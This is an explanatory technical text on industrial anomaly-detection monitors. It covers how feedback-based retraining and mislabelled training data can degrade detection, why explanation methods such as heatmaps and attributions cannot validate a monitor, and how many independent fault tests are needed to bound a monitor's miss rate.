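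Monitors that already had the full training set gained less. With the filter, the AUROC rose from 0.83 to 0.93 for toothbrushes and from 0.90 to 0.99 for metal nuts. Results got significantly worse for one category, a metal grid. Adding normal patches produced all of the improvement, while removing stored patches that resembled missed defects had almost no effect.

The dataset's labels took the place of the reviewer, so every correction was right. A wrong correction could do considerable damage. The full toothbrush store began with only 470 patches, and a single image has 784. In the researchers' example, the filter accepted about half of an image's patches, so one defective toothbrush labelled as normal could supply nearly half of the enlarged store.

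#### Updating the definition of normal

A plant that has changed since training may need a new reference for normal behaviour. Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Detection Fail?*, studied when such an update helps. They tested five detectors on SWaT, WADI and HAI, which gave 15 combinations. They measured the size of the residuals (prediction errors) at time t with

eₜ = ½ (rₜ − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (rₜ − μ)

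where rₜ is the list of p residuals, and μ and Σ are their mean and covariance in normal training data. A residual that is usually stable therefore counts for more than one that always fluctuates. If the reference still fits, the average of eₜ should be about p/2. The researchers took the median of eₜ in each hour, divided it by p/2, and took the median over all hours. They kept the old reference if the result was below 3 and updated it if the result was above 10. No combination fell in between.

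Updating made detection worse in all eight combinations where the rule was not to update. In one of them, a detector on SWaT, the AUROC fell from 0.89 to 0.52, hardly better than chance. In the seven combinations where the rule was to update, updating improved detection in four and made it slightly worse in three. Following the rule gave an average AUROC of 0.809, compared with 0.751 for never updating and 0.759 for always updating.

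The rule needs no labels, but it uses the whole recording, so an operator could apply it only after the recording ends. It also failed to transfer reliably to a batch process, where the rule recommended updating in 17 recordings but updating helped in only 5 of them.

Another result shows that lower prediction error on normal data does not guarantee better detection, so a repair needs testing on faults. Adapting one detector to newer normal data reduced its prediction error on normal operation by 27%. Its average precision at detecting attacks then either fell from 0.573 to 0.452 or rose to 0.593, depending on how the researchers fitted the reference.

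Feedback loops are also used outside experiments. *From Benchmarks to Production* (2026) describes a monitor for electricity production whose false alarms come mostly from conditions missing from the training data. Operators' feedback allows it to be retrained repeatedly. The paper compares the monitor's false alarms with those of individual detectors, but this comparison doesn't show how much the feedback contributed.

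### How feedback can do harm

Retraining can build a slow fault into the monitor's model of normal behaviour. Suppose the outlet valve in the pump example opens one second later each month, and the engineer retrains the monitor every month on the latest starts. The flow rises by 0.2 litres per second each second during a start, so a one-second delay changes the readings by at most 0.2 from one month to the next. The threshold during starts is 1.5, so the monitor raises no alarm, even after two years, when the valve opens 24 seconds late. If she had kept the first model, it would have raised an alarm in the eighth month.

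Raising a threshold can remove an early warning. Zhou and colleagues' monitor gave one before a pipe burst, at a moment labelled "normal". An engineer who trusted that label and raised the threshold until the alarm disappeared would have lost the chance to stop the pump.

Wrong labels can also put faults directly into the training data. Ozbek, Ojo and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Anomaly Detection Models for Industrial Control Systems*, measured the effect by adding SWaT attack readings to the normal training data of 11 detectors. They added readings equal to 1% to 10% of the clean data, chosen either at random or for being closest to the average normal state. In a third test, they added noise to normal readings instead. For seven of the detectors, the table gives the F1 score with clean data and the lowest score in any of these tests.

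| Detector | Clean data | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM autoencoder (reconstructs sequences) | 0.88 | 0.44 |
| Local outlier factor (compares local densities) | 0.88 | 0.22 |
| Autoencoder | 0.87 | 0.57 |
| Distance to the fifth-nearest neighbour | 0.85 | 0.20 |
| One-class SVM (draws a boundary around normal data) | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| PCA | 0.81 | 0.77 |
| Isolation forest (isolates readings by random splits) | 0.73 | 0.73 |

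Adding 1% of randomly chosen attack readings to the training data reduced the LSTM autoencoder's score from 0.88 to about 0.44 and the nearest-neighbour detector's from 0.85 to about 0.34. In the full training set, 1% is about 2,800 readings, or 46 minutes at one reading per second. A single unrecognised fault could easily last that long. Adding noise had little effect, but the researchers tested only one small noise level.

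The detectors that compare a reading with individual stored examples suffered most, because a few stored attack readings are enough to make similar attacks look normal. The monitor of Abbas and colleagues works similarly, so a reviewer can correct it with a few images, but for the same reason it would be sensitive to a few wrong labels. PCA and the one-class SVM were less accurate on clean data but much more stable, though they might also respond less to a correct label.

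The experiment is severe because readings from the same attack could appear in both the contaminated training data and the test, though this does resemble a continuing fault that someone has labelled as normal. But it is also lenient, because Ozbek and colleagues set each threshold on clean data with correctly labelled attacks. In a plant, the same labelling mistakes could affect the threshold too.

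### Safeguards

The most important safeguard is a fixed set of fault tests kept out of the training data. It should contain recorded faults, injected faults of several sizes, and at least one slow fault that lasts longer than the interval between updates. The engineer runs every new version on the whole set and investigates any fault that the previous version detected and the new one misses. She should also compare each version with the first, because losses too small to notice in one update can add up over several. When the plant gains a new mode, she adds faults in that mode and keeps the old tests.

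A new version can also run beside the old one for a while without controlling the alarms. The alarms that only the old version raises matter most, since the repair will remove them. Someone can check them against an inspection before switching over.

Data from a disputed period should stay out of training until there is evidence about what happened. Automatically pausing updates during alarms is not enough, because some detectors still lost their ability to separate attacks from normal operation when Shi, Xiang and colleagues paused updates during high alarm activity. Methods that adapt without labels, such as the one in *Correcting False Alarms from Unseen* (2025) for detecting anomalies in networks of linked records, may also need such evidence before they update, because new normal cases and new faults can both look unfamiliar.

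Other detectors can help find mistakes in the training data. In *From Benchmark Performance to Tool Deployment* (2026), the researchers ran every model in the comparison on the images it had learned as normal. Experts reviewed any image that six or more models flagged, and the researchers also reran the models without the flagged images. The flags did not change any labels automatically, which is sensible because the flagged images may include rare but normal cases that the monitor most needs to learn. This audit will miss defects that most of the models have learned to treat as normal.

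Inspectors who review only alarms tend to approve every one out of habit, and the system then learns from their mistaken approvals. *Automated visual inspection of CMS HGCAL silicon sensor surface* (2023) describes a system for checking particle detector sensors in which inspectors also review 10% of the images that the monitor classified as normal, to prevent this habit. These images can also reveal defects that the monitor missed.

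Finally, the engineer needs a way to reverse a change. She should save each version of the monitor with its threshold, training data and system model, and record who labelled each alarm and why. Deleting the added examples may not be enough to undo a change. The program of Abbas and colleagues, for instance, discards stored patches at random when the store is full, so removing a wrong image would not bring back the patches it displaced. If an inspection later shows that an alarm labelled as false was real, the engineer has to find every version trained on that label, which may include versions from several later repairs.

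## Why an explanation does not validate a monitor

Suppose a monitor raises an alarm about a pump, and the explanation attributes 80% of the score to the vibration sensor on the pump's bearing. An engineer knows that worn bearings vibrate, so she believes the alarm. After twenty alarms with equally sensible explanations, her manager decides that the monitor works. Their reasoning has four steps:

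1. The explanation describes what the monitor computed.
2. The signals it names are relevant to the fault.
3. The alarm is therefore right.
4. The monitor is therefore reliable.

Each step can fail even if the earlier ones hold. The 80% might reflect the explanation method much more than the monitor. The monitor might use the vibration sensor but respond to a cooling fan that ran on the test bench whenever engineers recorded a worn bearing. It might respond to real bearing vibration, which also rises briefly when a healthy pump starts. It might be right about all twenty alarms but miss thirty other worn bearings.

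### Explanations that ignore the model

An explanation is faithful if it describes what the model computed, even if the model was wrong. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested the faithfulness of heatmaps that explain image classifiers. In one test, the researchers replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers layer by layer, working back from the output, and recomputed the heatmap each time. In the other, they shuffled the training labels, trained a new network until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its heatmaps with those of a network trained on the correct labels. A faithful heatmap should change a great deal in both tests, because the model has changed.

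Heatmaps made from plain gradients changed when all the network's weights were random, as did those from Grad-CAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, a variant that discards negative gradients on the way back through the network, gave nearly the same heatmap as before. Its heatmaps looked much like the output of an edge detector, which outlines objects without a trained model. Someone who saw a neat outline of a bird could easily conclude that the network had recognised the bird.

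With integrated gradients, the bird remained visible after the researchers randomised many layers, but the signs of the attributions almost immediately stopped corresponding to the original ones. The method multiplies each gradient by the difference between the input and a baseline, so the input's shape remains visible whatever the gradient is. A display that shows only the size of each attribution would hide the change in signs.

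Later work has questioned how much the test results depend on the choice of images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images containing two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained separate models to recognise each. Guided backpropagation highlighted the object each model had learned to recognise and passed the modified test. The paper still accepts that an explanation unrelated to the model is useless for finding the model's defects.

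Researchers still use the original tests. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies them to models that locate objects in images. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) randomises a classifier's layers, finds that its heatmaps change, and takes this as a sign that the heatmaps show what the model uses. That conclusion is too strong, because a program that used the weights to generate a meaningless random pattern would also give different results for different weights. The test can rule out an explanation method, but passing it doesn't show that the explanations are correct.

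### What an exact attribution leaves open

An attribution can also mislead an engineer about how the monitor behaves even when it divides the score exactly. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved a result about methods that are both complete and linear, which include SHAP and integrated gradients. A method is complete if its shares add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the baseline. It is linear if, whenever the output is a sum of separate functions of each signal, a signal's share depends only on that signal's function.

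Suppose the score is such a sum, and fⱼ is the part that depends on signal j. The two properties then fix the signal's share:

φⱼ = fⱼ(xⱼ) − average of fⱼ over the baseline

The share depends on the score at the observed reading and at the baseline, but not on how the score changes near the observed reading. For example, two monitors might both add 0 to the score at a baseline temperature of 20 °C and 6 at the observed 80 °C. The first monitor's score rises throughout that range, while the second's peaks at 70 °C and then falls. Temperature gets a share of 6 in both, but cooling the machine by five degrees would lower the first monitor's score and raise the second's.

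The theorem generalises this example. Suppose an engineer uses a signal's share to decide whether the score rises or falls as that signal increases near the observed reading. Under any rule, her guaranteed chances of correctly identifying a rising score and a falling score add up to at most 1, which a coin toss also achieves. The same limit applies to deciding whether the monitor responds to small changes in a signal at all.

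The theorem has two main conditions. First, the signal must be able to vary around its observed value, and the baseline must include values outside that range. Second, the model must belong to a class flexible enough to combine either behaviour near the observation with almost any behaviour further away. Ordinary neural networks of reasonable size meet the second condition, but linear models do not, and most attribution methods describe linear models correctly. A plain gradient also gives the right answer for small enough changes.

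The result concerns the worst case, so Bilodeau and colleagues also tested networks trained on eight standard datasets. They changed one input at a time by up to 10% of its range and checked whether the attribution had predicted the effect. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to chance in almost every test. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but no method did much better than chance on images. None of the models was an anomaly detector, so the success rates may differ for plant monitors.

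A direct way to find out how a monitor responds to a signal is to change the signal and run the monitor again. Suppose the engineer considers changes of up to δ, an effect on the score matters if it reaches ε, and the score can change by at most L per unit of change in the signal. With n random changes, she notices an effect with probability of at least

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

For L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five runs give a 92% chance. But finding effects that depend on ten signals together takes about 20,000 runs, and the number of runs grows exponentially with the number of signals. It therefore takes few runs to check any one of a plant's 51 signals, but not to check every combination of them. A counterfactual has an advantage here because someone has already run the monitor on the changed input and seen the alarm clear.

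Retraining may also change an explanation. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) argue in a preprint, *The Attribution Impossibility*, that strongly correlated inputs can swap places in the ranking when only the random seed changes. An attacker can also manipulate an explanation.

### Replacing the highlighted part of a recording

A newer kind of faithfulness test changes the input instead of the model. *Toward Faithful Explanations in Acoustic Anomaly Detection* (Elrashid, Deschênes and colleagues, 2026) applies this kind of test to a monitor that uses the sound of an industrial wood planer to detect broken, stuck or unevenly thick boards. The monitor is an autoencoder trained on 4,327 normal ten-second recordings. It converts each recording into a spectrogram, which shows how loud each frequency is at each moment, and its anomaly score is the mean squared reconstruction error.

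To test an explanation, the researchers replace the parts of the recording that it highlights with the autoencoder's own reconstruction of them, which should sound more normal. If X is the original spectrogram, X̂ its reconstruction and M a mask that is 1 in the highlighted parts and 0 elsewhere, the new input is

X′ = M × X̂ + (1 − M) × X

They run the monitor on X′ and calculate

faithfulness = 1 − error(X′) / error(X)

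with negative values set to zero. A score near 1 means that nearly all the error disappeared along with the highlighted parts. A score near 0 means that those parts hardly mattered.

Suppose a recording has ten frames, one with an error of 11 and nine with an error of 1, for a total error of 20. An explanation highlights the frame with the error of 11. If the autoencoder reproduces the replacement for that frame perfectly and the other errors stay the same, the total error falls to 9 and the faithfulness score is 1 − 9/20 = 0.55. Highlighting any other frame would give 0.05. The test therefore identifies which explanation highlights the frame that raised the total error.

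The score doesn't show why that frame had a large error. If someone sounded a horn near the microphone, an explanation that highlighted the horn would also score 0.55, even though the alarm would be false. The score also doesn't show whether the alarm cleared, because the remaining error of 9 could still be above the threshold. The test also favours maps of the reconstruction error, because they highlight the frames with the largest errors. In the study, the error map scored highest for one of the two autoencoders when it highlighted only the few most anomalous parts.

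The researchers also compared the explanations with the moments at which experts marked an audible problem. The best method reached an F1 score of 0.63 for finding these moments. The comparison covers 46 of the 105 anomalous test recordings and excludes those with unclear sounds. It therefore provides little evidence about faults that are hard to hear, which are probably the ones for which an operator most needs the monitor.

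The study also shows that a model can give better explanations without better detection. One autoencoder was trained in the usual way, and the other was trained to fill in hidden patches of the spectrogram. The second gave more faithful explanations and matched the experts better, but its average AUROC over five training runs was 0.864, compared with 0.885 for the first. The difference is smaller than the variation between runs and may be due to chance, but choosing the model with the better explanations would still not have improved detection.

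### Correlations that nobody suspects

A faithful explanation should in principle reveal when a monitor relies on a misleading correlation, but people may not notice it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested whether they do in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, using models they built with known shortcuts. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to all the training images of one class, such as hand X-rays of children before puberty. They counted a model as relying on the shortcut if adding it to other images changed the prediction to that class more than 85% of the time. For comparison, they trained sound models for which this happened less than 10% of the time.

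When the researchers knew what to look for, heatmaps revealed the visible tag and stripes but were less effective for the blur. When no image contained the shortcut, explanations from the defective models were too similar to those from the sound models to give a reliable warning. Heatmaps also sometimes highlighted a tag that the model didn't rely on, so an engineer who trusted them could reject a sound model.

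Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use. Some participants saw only the predictions, and others also saw explanations in the form of heatmaps, scores for named concepts, or the training images that had most influenced the prediction. Participants who had not been warned about possible shortcuts could not detect them with any of these explanations. Among those who had been warned, only the concept scores helped, and only for visible shortcuts.

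Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) replied in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* that the explanations contain more information than people notice. They also found that one of the earlier measures, which compared heatmaps by visual similarity, couldn't separate an ideal heatmap from pure noise. On the measure for unknown shortcuts, an ideal heatmap that always revealed the shortcut scored 0.991, and noise scored 0.996. The measure is therefore poor evidence against heatmaps, but this criticism doesn't affect the study with human participants.

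For each shortcut, Cardozo and colleagues trained 100 models with it and 100 without it on simple drawings of shapes. They then trained a classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind to identify which came from models with the shortcut, and measured its accuracy on explanations from the remaining 30 of each. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Shortcut | Heatmaps | Influential training images | Concepts |
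|---|---|---|---|
| Small square in a corner | 80% | 89% | 72% |
| Vertical stripe | 83% | 88% | 71% |
| Noise over the whole image | 72% | 80% | 74% |

The classifier could often identify the defective models from their heatmaps even when the image lacked the shortcut, provided that the image belonged to the class the researchers had paired with the shortcut. But it had learned from labelled examples of models with the same shortcut. An engineer who doesn't suspect a shortcut has no such examples, so the two studies conflict less than their titles suggest. People can overlook signs of a shortcut in an explanation, and a program can find those signs after someone has thought of the shortcut and trained models with it.

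Both studies used images. A plant engineer may find a short list of named sensors easier to check, because she can ask whether each one should matter. She would easily catch a monitor that relied on the room's light switch. A monitor that relied on the test bench's cooling fan would be much harder to catch, because the fan affects the vibration sensor and the explanation would name that sensor, as she expects.

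An alarm can be false even if the monitor responds to the right part of the right signal. In the earlier example of the pump and flow meter, a healthy start and a blocked pipe gave the same explanation, and the engineer needed the tank level to tell them apart. She needs to know how often that explanation accompanies a real fault, and she can find out only by checking alarms against evidence from the plant.

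### A good explanation from a bad monitor

A correct explanation can prove little about a monitor. The three-sensor monitor, for example, replaces each reading with the mean of all three. If the true quantity is 0 and sensor 3 wrongly reads 5, the readings are (0, 0, 5), the mean is 1.67, and sensor 3 accounts for two-thirds of the squared error.

Suppose an untrained network outputs zero for every sensor. Its squared errors are 0, 0 and 25, so sensor 3 accounts for the whole score. This explanation is clearer than the other monitor's, and it identifies the correct sensor. It is also faithful, because those errors are exactly what the monitor computed. But when all three sensors correctly read 3, the untrained monitor's score is 9 + 9 + 9 = 27, higher than for the fault, while the other monitor's score is zero. Only a test on normal readings reveals this defect.

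Reviewing explanations also can't show how many faults a monitor misses. Suppose two monitors watch the same plant through 100 faults. One detects 90 and the other 30, and every alarm comes with an explanation that names the faulty part. A reviewer who reads only these explanations would give both monitors a perfect score. Koistinen and colleagues' monitor raised alarms for only 20 of the 41 attacks on the SWaT plant, and studying those alarms would not have revealed the other 21.

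The reviewer could also ask for explanations of windows without an alarm, but there are usually thousands of these for each missed fault. Elrashid and colleagues point out that autoencoders sometimes reconstruct anomalies well. When an autoencoder reconstructs a fault well, the reconstruction error is small, so the fault does not stand out on a map of the errors. Fung and colleagues could apply LEMNA to missed attacks only because they knew when the attacks had taken place.

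### What validation requires

An engineer can estimate how many faults a monitor misses only if she knows about faults independently of its alarms. Injecting faults gives her the most control, because she chooses the component, the size and the starting time. But the injected faults must resemble real ones. If they always start with a sudden jump, a monitor that reacts to jumps will pass the test and may still miss a valve that sticks gradually.

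Maintenance records show what was wrong with the plant. But technicians mostly inspect machines that triggered an alarm, so the records contain many confirmed alarms and few missed faults. If the monitor raised alarms for 18 of the 20 faults in the records, its miss rate looks like 10%. The true rate would be much higher if another 20 faults had gone unnoticed on machines that nobody opened. Inspecting machines on a schedule or at random corrects for this.

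The engineer also needs to test the monitor in conditions absent from its training data, such as a different season, a new operating mode or another machine of the same type. Splitting one recording, as in the ShaTS test, is not enough. She should fix the threshold before the test and report the false-alarm rate and the miss rate separately for each important type of fault and condition, because a combined score could hide that the monitor misses every slow leak.

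#### How many tests are enough

Suppose the monitor misses each fault with probability p. The chance that it detects all of n independent faults is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on the miss rate is the value of p for which this chance is only 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With 60 tests and no misses, the 95% upper confidence limit on the miss rate is 4.9%. If the true miss rate were any higher, 60 tests would produce no misses less than 5% of the time. With 300 tests and no misses, the limit is about 1%. A single miss in 60 tests would raise the limit to 7.7%.

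The tests must be independent. One fault that lasts ten minutes fills 60 ten-second windows, but detecting it in all of them counts as one successful test, not 60. With one successful test, the upper limit on the miss rate, at 95% confidence, is 95%, which is too high to be useful. The tests must also represent the faults the plant will have. If the 60 tests consist of ten for each of six fault types, the limit for any one type is 26%, even if the monitor detects every fault.

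A monitor must be tested for false alarms separately from missed faults, because one that always raises an alarm never misses a fault. Suppose an operator accepts one false alarm every six months on average. If false alarms occur independently at a constant rate, the monitor would have to run for about 18 months without one before the operator could be 95% confident that it meets this requirement. Reading explanations doesn't shorten the test, although monitoring a second machine of the same type might.

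#### The available evidence

Public datasets rarely allow tests this strict. Even if a monitor detected all 41 attacks in the SWaT recording, the upper limit on its miss rate would be about 7%, and only if the attacks were independent and representative. *SoK* (Lamberts, Pennekamp and colleagues, 2023) examined 609 papers that propose intrusion detectors for industrial systems. The papers used an average of only 1.3 datasets each. Researchers often chose data that favoured their method, and they used ambiguous measures.

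The datasets are also one-sided. *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (Kampourakis, Kampourakis and colleagues, 2026) catalogues 83 datasets from 18 earlier studies. Only 16% contain data from systems in real operation, and 86% concentrate on the late stage of an attack, when the attacker is already disrupting the plant. Only 8% follow an attack from the office network into the control system. Good results on most of these datasets might therefore not show whether a monitor detects the earlier stages. None of the 18 studies reported an evaluation on streaming data, the form in which a monitor receives readings in service.

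### What explanations can contribute

Explanations can still reveal that a monitor is defective, even though twenty sensible ones can't establish that it is sound. One alarm that depends on a physically impossible relation disproves the claim that the monitor uses only physically meaningful ones. Han and colleagues found the error in Kitsune's code from a similarly impossible value. Because heatmaps sometimes make a sound model look defective, the engineer should confirm a suspected defect by changing the suspicious signal and running the monitor again.

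An engineer can also use explanations to choose which tests to run. If most alarms about a pump depend on one flow meter, she should inject pump faults while that meter is stuck, drifting or missing. She can use explanations to check why the monitor passed an earlier test, too. If the explanation of each injected fault highlights only the moment her program altered the data, the monitor may be detecting the alteration, and she should repeat the test with a gradual start.

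*Explainable AI for Safe and Trustworthy Autonomous Driving* (Kuznietsov, Gyevnar and colleagues, 2024) reviews explanation methods for self-driving cars. It describes explanations as essential for safe and trustworthy systems and useful for finding faults and examining accidents. But it warns that heatmaps, Shapley values and attention weights (numbers that show how strongly a network combines parts of its input) can be plausible without being faithful to how the model works, so people may trust a system too much or too little. It also finds that researchers often evaluate these explanations only briefly, and calls for more study of the cases where they fail.

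The review therefore calls for explanations alongside rigorous testing, estimates of uncertainty, documentation and standards. ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, requires a numerical acceptance criterion or validation target for each hazard that comes from a system's limitations. An explanation doesn't supply such a number, but it can help engineers decide what to measure. In one method the review covers, a program searches for likely failures of a self-driving car and describes each one as a logical formula about events over time. Engineers can read the formula to see what went wrong, and the failure becomes a test case.

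Kuznietsov and colleagues also propose SafeX, a design in which several monitors check a car's perception, planning and control, so that one can catch what another misses. They present it as a concept and have not tested it. Its benefit would depend on the monitors failing for different reasons. If two monitors each miss 10% of faults independently, 1% of faults will get past both, but if they have the same weakness, as many as 10% could. Explanations could show whether the two rely on the same sensor, and engineers could then disable that sensor in a test and count the faults that neither monitor detects.
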